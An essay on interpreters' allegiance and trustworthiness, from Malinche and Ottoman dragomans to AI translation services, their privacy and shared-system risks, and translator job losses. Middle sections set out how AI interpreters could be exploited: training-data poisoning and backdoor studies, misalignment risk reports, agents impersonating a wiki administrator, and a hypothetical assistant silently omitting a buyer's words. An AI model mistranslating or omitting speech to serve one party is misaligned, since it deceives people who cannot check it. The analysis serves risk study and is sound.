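The two interpreters with the worst reputations of all worked for the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru. The evidence against both is poor.

In 1519, the Tabascans gave Hernán Cortés an enslaved young woman named Malinche, whom the Spanish called Doña Marina. She spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. At first she translated from Nahuatl into Maya, and a Spaniard named Jerónimo de Aguilar translated from Maya into Spanish. Later she learned Spanish and replaced him.

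The main charge against Malinche concerns the city of Cholula, where Cortés's men and their local allies massacred the inhabitants. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote that she learned of a planned ambush from a Cholulan woman and warned Cortés. Valdeón (2013), in *Doña Marina/La Malinche*, points out that little evidence supports this. Díaz was writing some thirty years later, and Cortés's own letter describes at length the warnings he had from his Tlaxcalan allies but mentions his interpreter only in passing, near the end. The historian Ross Hassig thinks the story was most likely fabricated to justify the massacre under Spanish law. Others suspect that the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to loot Cholula, fed Cortés false rumours.

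Even if Díaz was right, his account shows that Malinche spied by passing on a warning, not that she mistranslated anything. Nobody can compare what Cortés said with what the Aztecs heard. Ríos Castaño, in *Fictionalising interpreters*, notes that Díaz, who praised Malinche warmly, spoke no Nahuatl and could not have judged her translations either. Valdeón also rejects one modern biographer's claim that Malinche dared not change a word because bystanders who knew both languages would have reported her. Valdeón's reason is that the Spanish had so few people who could translate at all.

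It is also unclear whom she could have betrayed. She was not Cholulan, and if Díaz's account of her childhood is true, her own people had sold her. The Mexican anthropologist Barjau adds that there was no single country to betray, only rival kingdoms, some of which welcomed Cortés as an ally. The idea of Malinche as a traitor came much later. An anonymous novel of 1826, published soon after Mexico became independent, made her the villain of the conquest. Mexicans now use *malinchismo* for a servile preference for foreign things.

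Felipillo interpreted for Francisco Pizarro in Peru, where the Spanish captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 and later killed him. The chronicler Pedro Cieza de León, who was not there, says that Felipillo was in love with one of Atahualpa's wives and spread a rumour that Atahualpa was assembling an army. The nineteenth-century historian William Prescott wrote that witnesses' testimony at Atahualpa's trial changed greatly in Felipillo's translation.

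Inca Garcilaso de la Vega, writing some eighty years after the events, gives a different explanation. By his account, Felipillo knew little Spanish and not much of the Incas' language. When a friar explained the Trinity, Felipillo translated it as "three and one make four". Garcilaso says that Felipillo reversed the meaning of things because he did not understand them, not out of malice, though the consequences were terrible. Cieza and Garcilaso could each be right about a different occasion, but neither offers proof. Peruvians still call a politician a *felipillo* if they think he lies or gives in to foreigners.

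A disaster of this kind makes the interpreter convenient to blame. The defeated can say a traitor ruined them, and the victors can say their interpreter misled them. To use invented figures again, suppose that one interpreter in ten is dishonest, and that after a disaster people blame 95% of dishonest interpreters and 80% of honest ones. An accusation then raises the probability that an interpreter was dishonest from 10% to only about 12%.

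A good reputation is weak evidence too. Nobody in the embassy accused Li, and its members praised his work.

### What it would take to exploit an AI interpreter

Four things have to be true before anyone can exploit an AI interpreter in the way Li exploited his position:

1. The AI translates between people who cannot check it.
2. Someone would gain if the translations changed.
3. That someone can influence the system.
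4. The change escapes notice for long enough to matter.

The first is already true of many private conversations through earphones or a phone. It is less true of public posts, because bilingual readers can compare the translation with the original. The other three depend on who the exploiter is. The obvious candidates are the company that runs the system (or a government that can give it orders), an outsider who tampers with what the system learns from, and the model itself.

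None of the well-known machine translation scandals, such as Facebook's mistranslated greeting or NHK's subtitles, has turned out to be deliberate. But this is limited reassurance, because historians took two hundred years to establish what Li had done, and they succeeded only because he described it in letters that the Vatican kept.

### The company, or a government behind it

The operator of an AI interpreter has more control over it than anyone ever had over Li. The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions sent with each request, and can change both overnight. A setting like the one that deletes swear words in Microsoft's service could soften criticism of a president or replace the name of a disputed island.

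A company has a less obvious motive to misuse its position as interpreter, since its customers pay for accurate translation and a scandal would drive them away. A shop that translates reviews of its own products is an exception, because it could benefit from making them more favorable. A government has stronger reasons. It might want to know a foreign delegation's lowest price, or make a dissident sound more violent to readers abroad. Many governments can also compel companies on their territory to cooperate.

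Whether anyone would notice depends mostly on how many people the change affected. If a service mistranslated a president's name for everyone, bilingual users would complain within hours. A change that applied only to one delegation's accounts or one subject would reach far fewer people who could recognise it. A suspicious user could put the same sentence through another account, but language models often translate the same sentence differently each time, so a different result would prove little. The company's own engineers might be the most likely to find the change, and one of them might tell someone outside the company.

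A government in this position can learn a great deal by reading both sides of a negotiation, and it may not need to alter the translation to exploit its access. Altering a sentence would add a risk of discovery, so spying is the more likely abuse. Comparing translations would not reveal it, because spying leaves no trace in the text.

There is good evidence that operators and governments have control over translations, and that in many private conversations nobody can check them. They also have plausible motives to exploit this, especially governments. But there is no evidence that any operator has deliberately changed translations to exploit its users.

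### Someone who tampers with the training text

An outsider without access to the company's settings can still tamper with a translation system, because these systems learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) changed how a German–English system translated words of their choice, for example by making it insert an insult before a person's name, using tampered text equal to only 0.02% of the training data.

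In one set of tests, which used a larger share of tampered text, the more refined of the researchers' two methods succeeded between 40% and 93% of the time, depending on the words. The methods were meant to make the system mistranslate only the chosen words, so that ordinary quality tests would not show a problem. A defence the researchers tried helped only partly. They expected languages with little text online to be more vulnerable, because developers use nearly all the text they can find in those languages. Those languages also tend to have fewer bilingual users who can complain.

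Wang and colleagues trained their own systems rather than attacking a product. Today's language models are trained differently and on far more text, but size alone does not seem to protect them. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 tampered documents could make a language model produce gibberish when its input contained a chosen phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and the experiment did not test whether so few documents could produce a believable mistranslation.

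Strange translations of single names have also appeared in a live product. In January 2016, users found that Google Translate was turning "Russian Federation" into "Mordor", the villain's land in *The Lord of the Rings*, when translating from Ukrainian into Russian. Google attributed the error to its automatic system, which learned from patterns in existing texts. Many Ukrainians were using the nickname at the time, so the error could have arisen without anyone planning it, but a deliberate change would have looked the same to users.

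The "Mordor" case also shows the limits of this kind of attack. Users quickly spotted the change, and Google corrected it. An outsider can target a word but not easily a particular conversation, so anyone who translates that word might notice the change. This would suit a propagandist who wants a large audience better than the seller's rival, who wants to mislead one buyer. The safest target for the attacker would be a rarely used term in a language that few people check.

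### The model itself

The last candidate is the most like Li, because the interpreter itself would be pursuing an aim that neither party gave it. AI researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The most relevant evidence is about misalignment in general. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) on how dangerous its models might be. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that widespread, severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The company also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

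METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

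The review is about catastrophic harm rather than translation, and its main reassurance, that a model may lack the ability to cause a catastrophe without being stopped, applies poorly to translation. Changing "if you pay half" to "when you pay half" takes no more ability than translating the sentence correctly. When two people share no language, there may also be nobody in the conversation who could notice the change.

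It is much less clear what a model would gain from this. Li wanted something specific from the emperor and knew he might never have such a chance again. A translation app that handles one short exchange after another has no comparable reason to mislead a seller and a buyer. Current models show little sign of having lasting aims that mistranslating a sale would serve.

However, a model may not need aims of its own to exploit the interpreter's position if its users give it a task besides translating. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over an old German-language wiki to work together on their tasks. Some of them posed as its administrator, using a username with one letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to calling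 such agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human. The incident did not involve translation, but it shows that agents working on a task can mislead people about who is speaking.

Suppose a buyer tells an AI assistant to get her the best price and to translate while she bargains. She says to the seller, "We have no other supplier, but this is too expensive." The assistant could help her by leaving out the part about having no other supplier. The seller might then lower his price, and the buyer would not know that the omission was the reason.

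## Allegiance: whose interpreter is it?

An assistant that translates for both sides while bargaining for the buyer serves the buyer's interests, and the seller would speak more carefully if he knew. Human interpreters raise the same problem. Allegiance means whose interests an interpreter serves, and it can come from a salary, a threat, a shared faith or, with software, the way a company built it.

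Loyalty doesn't make an interpreter competent. When President Jimmy Carter visited Poland in 1977, his interpreter turned "when I left the United States" into "when I abandoned the United States", according to NPR's *Trump's Recently Disclosed Putin Conversation Is 'Nixon All Over Again'* (2017). A replacement had taken over by the second day. An interpreter who works for the other side may be skilled and honest. Allegiance still matters, because it affects how an interpreter handles an unclear sentence and what he later does with what he heard.

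Employers have often cared about loyalty at least as much as skill. In 1608, Teodoro Dandolo offered the Venetian state his knowledge of Persian, Turkish, Arabic and "Indian". Rizzi (2021) recounts in *Interpreting in Early Modern Diplomacy* that the Board of Trade refused to train him as an official interpreter. Dandolo had become a Christian, but some members feared that he would still favour Muslim countries. Four months later, the same board licensed him as a broker for Ottoman merchants in Venice, presumably because it thought disloyalty would do less damage in that job than in diplomacy.

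### Hiring theirs or training your own

A state that needs an interpreter can hire a local who already knows both languages or teach the foreign language to its own people. The scholar Michael Cronin calls locally hired interpreters "heteronomous" and home-trained ones "autonomous". *The empire talks back* (Cronin 2002) describes a shift from local to home-trained interpreters. Garane notes that one of Cronin's examples is the French traders who learned the languages of North American Indians in the seventeenth century.

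Local interpreters are cheaper and usually better, since they grew up with the language and know the officials. But the other ruler has power over their families and property. Training interpreters at home takes years, and they may never sound natural, but their careers depend on the state that taught them.

At first, the embassies in Istanbul used local interpreters, the dragomans who turned ambassadors' threats into pleas. Many came from a small group of Catholic families that intermarried. Members of the Pisani and Testa families worked for several European embassies, so an ambassador's secrets might pass through a man whose cousin worked for a rival power. The sultan could also punish a dragoman more easily than an ambassador. In 1649, during a war with Venice, the Ottomans strangled Giovanni Antonio Grillo, the Venetian embassy's chief dragoman.

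Money made allegiances even harder to judge. Hürrem Bey, a convert from the Italian city of Lucca, was an official dragoman of the Ottoman government. Between 1573 and 1577, he drew pay from his master, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, and also took rewards from Philip II of Spain, the Austrian ambassador and the Venetians. Rizzi sees such rewards as a way of building trust. They gave Hürrem a reason to be useful to all his patrons, but each of them must have wondered what he was doing for the others.

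Venice began training its own young interpreters in 1551, and France followed in 1669 by sending boys to train with Capuchin friars in Istanbul and Izmir. The Venetian scheme attracted very few recruits, according to Rizzi. The historian Natalie Rothman has shown that Venice filled many of the places with sons of the same local families it distrusted, so it still depended on them.

Venice kept them on because their suspect connections were also useful. Rothman gives the example of Lorenzo Capessich, a Venetian subject from the Dalmatian coast who applied for a broker's licence in 1621. He cited his twelve years in Turkey and his many friends there as qualifications, and Venice accepted him enthusiastically.

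France later tried to make local interpreters loyal by educating them. Tryuk's *L'interprète en Afrique coloniale* describes a school that opened in 1856 in Saint-Louis, in what is now Senegal. The French called it the School of Hostages and forced local chiefs to send their sons there, partly to stop the chiefs from turning against France. In Vietnam, France set up a College of Interpreters and tried to supervise translation by law. Vo's *Examining the College of Interpreters and translation issues in colonial Vietnam, 1862–90* reports that neither measure brought the local interpreters under control.

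Tryuk doubts that anyone can sort interpreters into loyal and disloyal by origin. She cites Boubou Penda, a former soldier who interpreted for the French administrator Ernest Noirot in Guinea. Penda earned 30 francs a month but acquired slaves, herds of livestock and two sacks of gold. When a court tried him for his abuses, Noirot defended him as a faithful servant of France, and said that in 19 years Penda's affection for him had been tied to self-interest. Penda died in prison in 1905, and Noirot lost his post.

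Tryuk concludes that such men belonged fully to neither side. This seems right about Penda, who served Noirot and robbed the people Noirot governed. But a state has to decide how to recruit interpreters before it knows each candidate, when their origins are among the few things it can go by.

### Witkoff and the Kremlin's interpreters

Governments now usually bring their own interpreters to important meetings. But Donald Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, who speaks no Russian, relied on the Kremlin's interpreters when he met Vladimir Putin on 11 February, 13 March and 11 April 2025, an American official and two Western officials told NBC News.

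Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, called this "a very bad idea". He had listened to Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings and found that "the language is never the same" (Fenbert, 2025, *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*). The White House replied that Witkoff followed all security protocols, which does not answer McFaul's point about language.

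Two honest interpreters would also choose different words, so McFaul's observation is weaker than it sounds. No mistranslation from the three meetings is publicly known. But if there was one, Witkoff could not have noticed it, and the only people who could have told him worked for Putin.

He also lost the help an interpreter can give beyond accurate translation. One of the Western officials pointed out that Witkoff could not understand what the Russians said to each other. His own interpreter could have told him, and might also have given advice. Harry Obst, who interpreted for seven American presidents, told NPR that he read the same briefing papers as the president and sometimes whispered corrections to Ronald Reagan, for example that the treaty under discussion was SALT II, not SALT I.

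The Soviet side used its interpreters in the same way. In Meduza's *Like the failed summit before the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2018), one of them recalled that after a meeting with Reagan, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took him into a secure room and asked how he thought it had gone. The interpreter said Reagan did not want to make matters worse and needed the coming summit too. Putin could ask his interpreters for this kind of judgement after each meeting with Witkoff, but Witkoff had nobody to ask.

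### Why Nixon preferred the Soviet interpreter

Richard Nixon held private meetings with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at which the only interpreter was a Soviet one, Viktor Sukhodrev. This was a choice, since an American interpreter was available. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first full session of the 1972 Moscow summit lists one, named Krimer.

According to Obst, Nixon wanted to hide the talks from his own secretary of state, William Rogers. American interpreters write the official report of a meeting, so without an American interpreter there would be no report for Rogers to read. Nixon gave another reason in his memoirs, which Fox News (2015) quotes. He considered Sukhodrev a superb linguist and felt that Brezhnev "would speak more freely if only one other person was present".

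Both reasons may be true, but there is good independent evidence for the secrecy. According to the National Security Archive (2007), Soviet documents show that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, met the Soviet ambassador in February 1972 to discuss what Rogers did and did not know. The ambassador, who was about to meet Rogers, remarked in his report that the situation was unique.

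The two leaders met this way again in the Oval Office on 18 June 1973. Rogers came in only after the private talk had ended, and the Soviet foreign minister remarked that Nixon and Brezhnev must have settled everything in the previous hour (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day). This meeting left an American record because Nixon was secretly taping his office, although Obst says such meetings left none. The Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* gives a transcript.

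A secret tape was no use to Rogers, though, and the State Department was still missing records years later. In October 1985, it sent the Secretary of State a classified history of the summits of the 1970s. In the covering note to *Study on U.S.-Soviet Summits, 1972-1979*, High (1985) explains that the department had asked the White House for presidential papers on certain conversations and would revise the study afterwards.

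So "one's own interpreter" is ambiguous when the party is a government. An American interpreter would have been loyal to the whole US government, including Rogers, and Nixon wanted someone who would not report to Rogers. Sukhodrev reported to Moscow, but Brezhnev had heard the conversation anyway. NPR reports that Shevardnadze also once relied on the other side's interpreter, asking that only the American one attend a discussion.

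To get this privacy, Nixon gave up his own check on the translation. A president can also use his own interpreter and suppress the record. In 2019, *The Washington Post* reported that Trump had taken his interpreter's notes after a 2017 meeting with Putin in Hamburg.

### When a biased interpreter can help

McFaul's objection assumes that an interpreter with the wrong allegiance makes communication worse. This is usually true, but economists have found exceptions. In *Communication via a strategic mediator*, Ivanov (2010) studied an adviser who knows a fact, a decision-maker who doesn't, and a go-between with aims of his own. He proved that however much the adviser's interests differ from the decision-maker's, some biased go-between would serve the decision-maker as well as the best possible neutral one.

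The reason is that an adviser who wants something has a motive to exaggerate, and a biased go-between can make exaggeration risky. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) gives a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a seller knows that a buyer's field needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 tonnes of fertiliser, each equally likely. The buyer wants exactly what the field needs, but the seller wants to sell her 0.6 tonnes more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount sold and the amount they want.

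With a faithful interpreter, the buyer cannot rely on exact numbers. If she did, a seller whose customer needed nothing would say "one tonne", because the 0.6 tonnes he wants to sell is closer to 1 than to 0. At best, he can tell her either "none" or "some". When he says "some", she buys 2 tonnes, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Her average squared error is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the interpreter secretly wants the buyer to buy a whole tonne too much. If so, he turns "none" into "one" and "one" into "two or three". If she needs nothing, the seller now takes a risk by saying "one", because she may hear "two or three" and buy about 2.4 tonnes, far more than even the seller wants, so he does better by telling the truth. The buyer therefore gets three informative messages instead of two, and her average squared error falls to about 0.2, although the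 interpreter sometimes misleads her.

This interpreter is biased in the same direction as the seller, but more strongly. Ivanov's interpreter is biased in the opposite direction and would want her to buy less than she needs. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes how such an interpreter helps by deliberately blurring what he passes on. Alonso (2022) points out that in both cases the benefit comes largely from the added noise. An interpreter with no bias, or with a weaker version of the seller's, cannot improve on a direct conversation.

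The result depends on conditions that two people with no common language can rarely meet. The buyer and seller both have to know how likely the interpreter is to distort the message and by how much. Somebody's behaviour also has to be unpredictable, because Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) found in *Hierarchical cheap talk* that a chain of go-betweens cannot improve communication if everyone follows a fixed plan. In the fertiliser example, the unpredictability comes from doubt about the interpreter's aims. If the seller wanted to sell more than one extra tonne, the buyer could not believe anything he said, and this interpreter would not help.

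An interpreter's bias also doesn't help when the speaker has no wish to exaggerate. A patient describing her symptoms wants the doctor to understand them, so a distortion hurts them both. These models also give no reason to expect Witkoff to benefit from the Kremlin's interpreters, who presumably want only what Putin wants.

### Does software take sides?

Translation software can still favor one side, because the people who choose it, pay for it, train it and store what passes through it have interests, even if the program does not. It does avoid some of the pressures on a human interpreter, since it has no relatives at a rival embassy and cannot be bribed with gifts or threatened with death.

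Often only one party chooses the translation tool. Bihun (2023), in *Gábor Bella to The Guardian on AI Translators*, mentions the AI translation tools that American migration agencies use. An applicant has little say in which tool an agency uses or how well it handles her language. If a bad translation makes her story look inconsistent, she suffers the consequences, and the agency may have no reason to suspect its software.

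Whoever pays for an AI interpreter can ask for changes or switch to another provider. A telephone company that buys one for its helpline wants short, calm calls, and it may be happy with an interpreter that tones down what angry customers say. With a free service, neither speaker is the paying customer, and the provider has to benefit in some other way, perhaps through advertising or the data it collects.

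Training can give a model a slant that nobody intended. Cambridge Blog's *AI language technologies are powerful but not without limits* (2025) gives the example of asking language models why someone tipped 5% at a restaurant. They suggest bad service, a tight budget or a miscalculation, and miss the possibility that the person lives in a country where small tips are normal. The example concerns general knowledge, not translation, but people also ask AI interpreters to explain puzzling remarks. If an American and a foreigner did so during a conversation, both would get explanations based on the American's assumptions.

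Finally, governments can pressure the company, much as the sultan could pressure the dragomans. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, requires American companies to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if they store it abroad. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A customer might never learn of such a request.

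How much the interpreter's allegiance matters depends on the conversation. A company in California has no stake in where a driver in Jakarta picks up a tourist, so its software is neutral enough for that exchange. But if American and Indonesian officials negotiated tariffs through the same software, the Indonesians would be relying on a company that the American government could put under legal pressure.

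### What the interpreter hears

Rizzi reports that in 1512 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque imprisoned one of his interpreters, Francisco de Albuquerque, on the accusation that he knew his employer's secrets. An interpreter can hardly avoid learning them. Modern governments deal with this by vetting interpreters in advance, and Obst says an American president's interpreter needs at least a top-secret clearance.

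A translation service can store every word, and its operator can search the conversations of millions of customers at once, whereas a human interpreter forgets most of what he hears and can sit in only one meeting at a time. Confidentiality therefore depends mainly on where the translation happens and what the company keeps.

The safest place is the user's own device. Apple has said that the models behind its live translation run on the device, in which case the company need not receive the conversation at all. Most other services send the words to the company's computers, and the terms differ:

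- Google's Meet keeps no audio, although the speech has to pass through the company's servers.
- OpenAI's standard terms for developers in 2025 allowed it to keep their data for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It did not train on the data unless the developer agreed.
- DeepL, a German translation company, has long deleted paying customers' texts after translating them, but reserved the right to keep free users' texts and train on them.

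These are promises, and a user cannot check whether a company keeps them. They can also fail by accident. In 2017, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that ordinary web searches turned up texts people had pasted into the free website Translate.com, including dismissal letters and contracts from the oil company Statoil. A court can also override a promise. In May 2025, an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted at its users' request, and the order remained in force until September.

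The terms also cover only one of the people talking. A seller who speaks to a buyer wearing translating earphones has accepted no terms. He could see a human interpreter in the room, but with the earphones he may not know which company, if any, is receiving his voice.

### One system, two systems or a shared one

Two parties who use AI interpreters can arrange them in three ways:

| Arrangement | Who could slant the translation | Who could read the conversation |
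|---|---|---|
| The seller's system translates for both | The seller or his provider, in both directions | The seller's provider |
| Each party uses its own system | Each party's provider, in one direction | Both providers |
| Both use one system that neither controls | The shared provider, in both directions | The shared provider |

Relying on the other side's translation system is similar to Witkoff's reliance on the other side's interpreters. It is fine for buying a train ticket, and it may be the only choice for someone who arrives at a police station without a phone. In a negotiation, it gives the party that supplies the system a great deal of power. Even an honest party has reason to avoid supplying it, since the other side may blame any later misunderstanding on the translation.

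If each party brings its own system, it matters which one translates what. By diplomatic custom, each leader's interpreter translates that leader's words into the other language, so the speaker can trust the interpreter. With translating earphones, the listener's device does the translating instead. The buyer can then be fairly sure that nobody on the seller's side altered his words, but the seller has to trust her device to translate him fairly, and he will not hear the translation. Two interpreters can also check each other if both hear everything.

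A shared system run by an outsider suits parties who distrust each other more than they distrust the outsider. Neither party can instruct it to favour them, and it is probably the best arrangement for two small firms negotiating a sale. But two governments using such a system would let a company, and perhaps a third government, hear everything. They could keep the conversation private by running the software on computers they both control, but someone else would still have trained the model.

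For high-stakes talks, it is better for each side to have its own interpreter, preferably a human who can also advise. Two translation systems may be less separate than they look, because the seller's app and the buyer's earphones may carry different brands but send both halves of the conversation to the same company's model.

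## What changes when a few systems translate for everyone

The seller's app and the buyer's earphones can run on the same model, and so can the phones of a thousand other sellers and buyers. Even if nobody's translations get worse, errors that used to affect different people at different times can now affect everyone who uses that model at once.

### The same ten failures, arranged differently

Suppose 1,000 sellers each tell a foreign buyer that the deposit is non-refundable. If each pair has its own interpreter, and each interpreter has a 1% chance of turning "non-refundable" into "refundable", about ten buyers will think they can get their deposit back. The number will vary, but if the same 1,000 conversations were repeated many times, it would exceed 20 less than once in every 500 repetitions.

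Now suppose all 1,000 pairs use one system, which has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that reverses the term everywhere. The expected number of failures is still ten, but exactly ten failures will never happen. Either every buyer understands or none does. Several competing systems would fall somewhere in between, as long as their faults are independent:

| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance of no failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
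|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate interpreters | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| Five systems with 200 conversations each | 10 | 95% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared system | 10 | 99% | 1% |

An individual buyer faces a 1% risk in every row, but the arrangement matters to anyone responsible for all 1,000 conversations. The best arrangement depends on how the total harm grows as more conversations go wrong. Neighbours can correct ten families who misunderstand an evacuation order, but if every family that speaks the language misunderstands it, nobody can correct them, and rescuers have a hundred times as many people to find.

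But the conversations might be between commanders on two sides of a border, where a single misunderstanding could start a war. With separate interpreters, at least one failure is almost certain, while the shared system has a 99% chance of avoiding any.

Real faults seldom affect every conversation. Language models vary their wording, and an error often depends on the rest of the sentence, so a fault might affect only 300 of the conversations. A consistent slant is more worrying than an accidental error, because the slants of separate interpreters partly cancel out across a country, but the slant of a single system does not.

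### Who would notice

If translation errors are scattered among buyers, a buyer who wrongly believes her deposit is refundable can discover the mistake by asking around, because 990 other buyers know that such deposits are non-refundable. Asking around doesn't help if the same error reached all of them, because everyone she asks will confirm it.

If ten buyers each demand a refund from a different seller, they look like customers who didn't listen. The translation becomes the likely cause once a thousand buyers make the same demand, but by then they have already paid.

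Someone who knows both languages can catch a translation error earlier. In 2026, the BBC's Welsh-language service posted on Facebook about two farmers who had sheared sheep for 24 hours for charity. In Facebook's English translation, they had completed "an ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money "to remember two of the victims". A Bluesky user pointed out the error. Holderness (2026) passed the story on to other journalists in *Trust tech translation?* but had to ask Welsh-speaking readers to confirm the correction.

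The number of people who can check a translation affects how much damage a shared fault does. If someone spots and reports the error in one of every 100 affected conversations, the first report will come, on average, at about the hundredth conversation. If someone reports it in only one of every 10,000, the first report will come at about the ten-thousandth. Halving the number of people who can check therefore doubles the harm from each shared fault before anyone reports it.

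A bilingual person who reports a fault in a shared translation system can protect everyone who uses it afterwards, while correcting a human interpreter usually helps only the people in that conversation. But good translation software gives people less reason to learn a language or to earn a living from one.

### Fewer jobs for translators

The number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose steeply until about 2010, when Google Translate took off, and then almost stopped growing. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number has fallen markedly in the past five years, and that translators' share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. For the first time, their typical wage is consistently below the economy-wide average.

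The timing alone doesn't show that software was the cause. Llanos-Paredes and Frey (*Lost in translation*, VoxEU, 2025) compared 695 local labour markets. Google released its translation app in all of them at once, but translator employment did worse in the areas where people used the app more.

The result held up in an instrumental variable analysis, which tries to isolate differences in use that the local job market could not have caused, and in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. That figure is not a count of translators who lost their jobs.

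Bureau Works, which sells translation software, objects that the jobs may have moved to countries such as Brazil or Vietnam. That doesn't easily explain why the areas that used Google Translate more did worse. If the jobs did move, undetected errors would also be less of a concern, since translators in Vietnam can spot mistakes as well as translators in the United States.

The study also found that areas that used machine translation heavily had fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the decline was milder in engineering and IT. This result matters more for catching errors than the first, because a bilingual nurse or sales clerk is more likely than a professional translator to overhear a bad translation, and employers now have less reason to hire bilingual staff.

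Large language models seem to have made things worse for freelance translators. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) describes a Swedish union's survey in which 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to find work and 46% said it was pushing pay down.

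The evidence from Belgium and China is less bleak. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports on 114 Belgian translators. In 2024, turnover fell for roughly a third of them, stayed the same for another third and rose for the rest. Fan (樊, 2026) reports in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* that the Chinese translation industry's output shrank in 2025, but its workforce was growing by 0.9% a year and had reached about 6.9 million. The output figures exclude technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the business may have moved to them.

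### Correcting the machine for less money

Many translators who still have work now correct machine output, a task the industry calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, said that checking a machine's work properly was "two or three times harder" than translating, because he had to examine both texts at once.

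Many experienced translators refuse such work, and less skilled people replace them. This hurts accuracy, because spotting errors takes more expertise in fluent text than in clumsy text. Colliander describes a medical translator who found that an AI had changed "μ" (micro) to "milli", which made a dose a thousand times too high. A bilingual person with no medical training could easily have missed it. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, warns that translators who habitually hand routine work to software may also lose some of their judgement.

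Human corrections are still worth paying for. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit, has used AI to help translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles. In its study of 119 of them, reported by Colliander, human editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The association's founder concluded that nobody should publish such text unchecked. Even with editors, some of the association's articles contained false references, and Wikipedia restricted several of its translators.

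### How much of the decline is due to AI

Translators had insecure work before chatbots. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 European audiovisual translators in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and found persistent insecurity. In Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*, 77% of independent language professionals were worried about pressure on prices. Michigan Public reported in June 2024 that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had still not arrived.

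Translators have lost work to other causes at the same time as AI. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) follows the owner of a small Chinese translation company whose revenue halved when the pandemic stopped international conferences. Foreign firms then cut back in China just as AI translation improved. She recovered by specialising in medicine. Biel similarly points out that journalists blamed automation for a 17% cut in the European Commission's translation staff and overlooked the work the Commission had outsourced.

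The best-known closure also has mixed causes. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's leading schools for interpreters, will end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Fan notes that many observers blame AI, but the college that owns the institute cited its finances, and the closure includes programmes in other subjects, such as arms control.

Enrolments in languages other than English at American colleges peaked in 2009, long before chatbots, and the Modern Language Association counted 16.6% fewer in 2021 than in 2016. Free translation software may have contributed to the decline, but so did budget cuts and the end of many language requirements. Korean enrolments rose by 38% over the same five years, probably because of Korean music and television, so people evidently still study a language when they want more from it than a translation.

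Translation software has reduced translators' work and pay, but it is much less clear that the world is running out of people who can check its output. Most bilingual people learned their languages from their families or by moving abroad, and never worked as translators. Tens of millions of people know both Spanish and English. A shortage is more likely in specialist fields and in languages that few outsiders learn.

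The supply of new specialists may be the hardest thing to replace. According to Huxiu, Chinese beginners used to gain experience on cheap, simple jobs. AI now does most of these, and clients with difficult work want translators with years of experience. Today's experts can keep checking AI translations for a while, but it is unclear how new experts will gain the experience to succeed them.

### When the service stops

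An outage at least misleads nobody, since both people can tell that translation has stopped. Its harm depends on whether anyone else can interpret. On 12 June 2025, a faulty change to Google's cloud systems spread around the world within seconds and disrupted many services for hours. A tourist can wait that long, but a patient may not be able to in an emergency department that has cancelled its contract with human interpreters.

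A company can also withdraw its service from a country. Google shut down Google Translate in mainland China in October 2022, citing low usage, and OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024. Chinese users lost little because they had good domestic alternatives.

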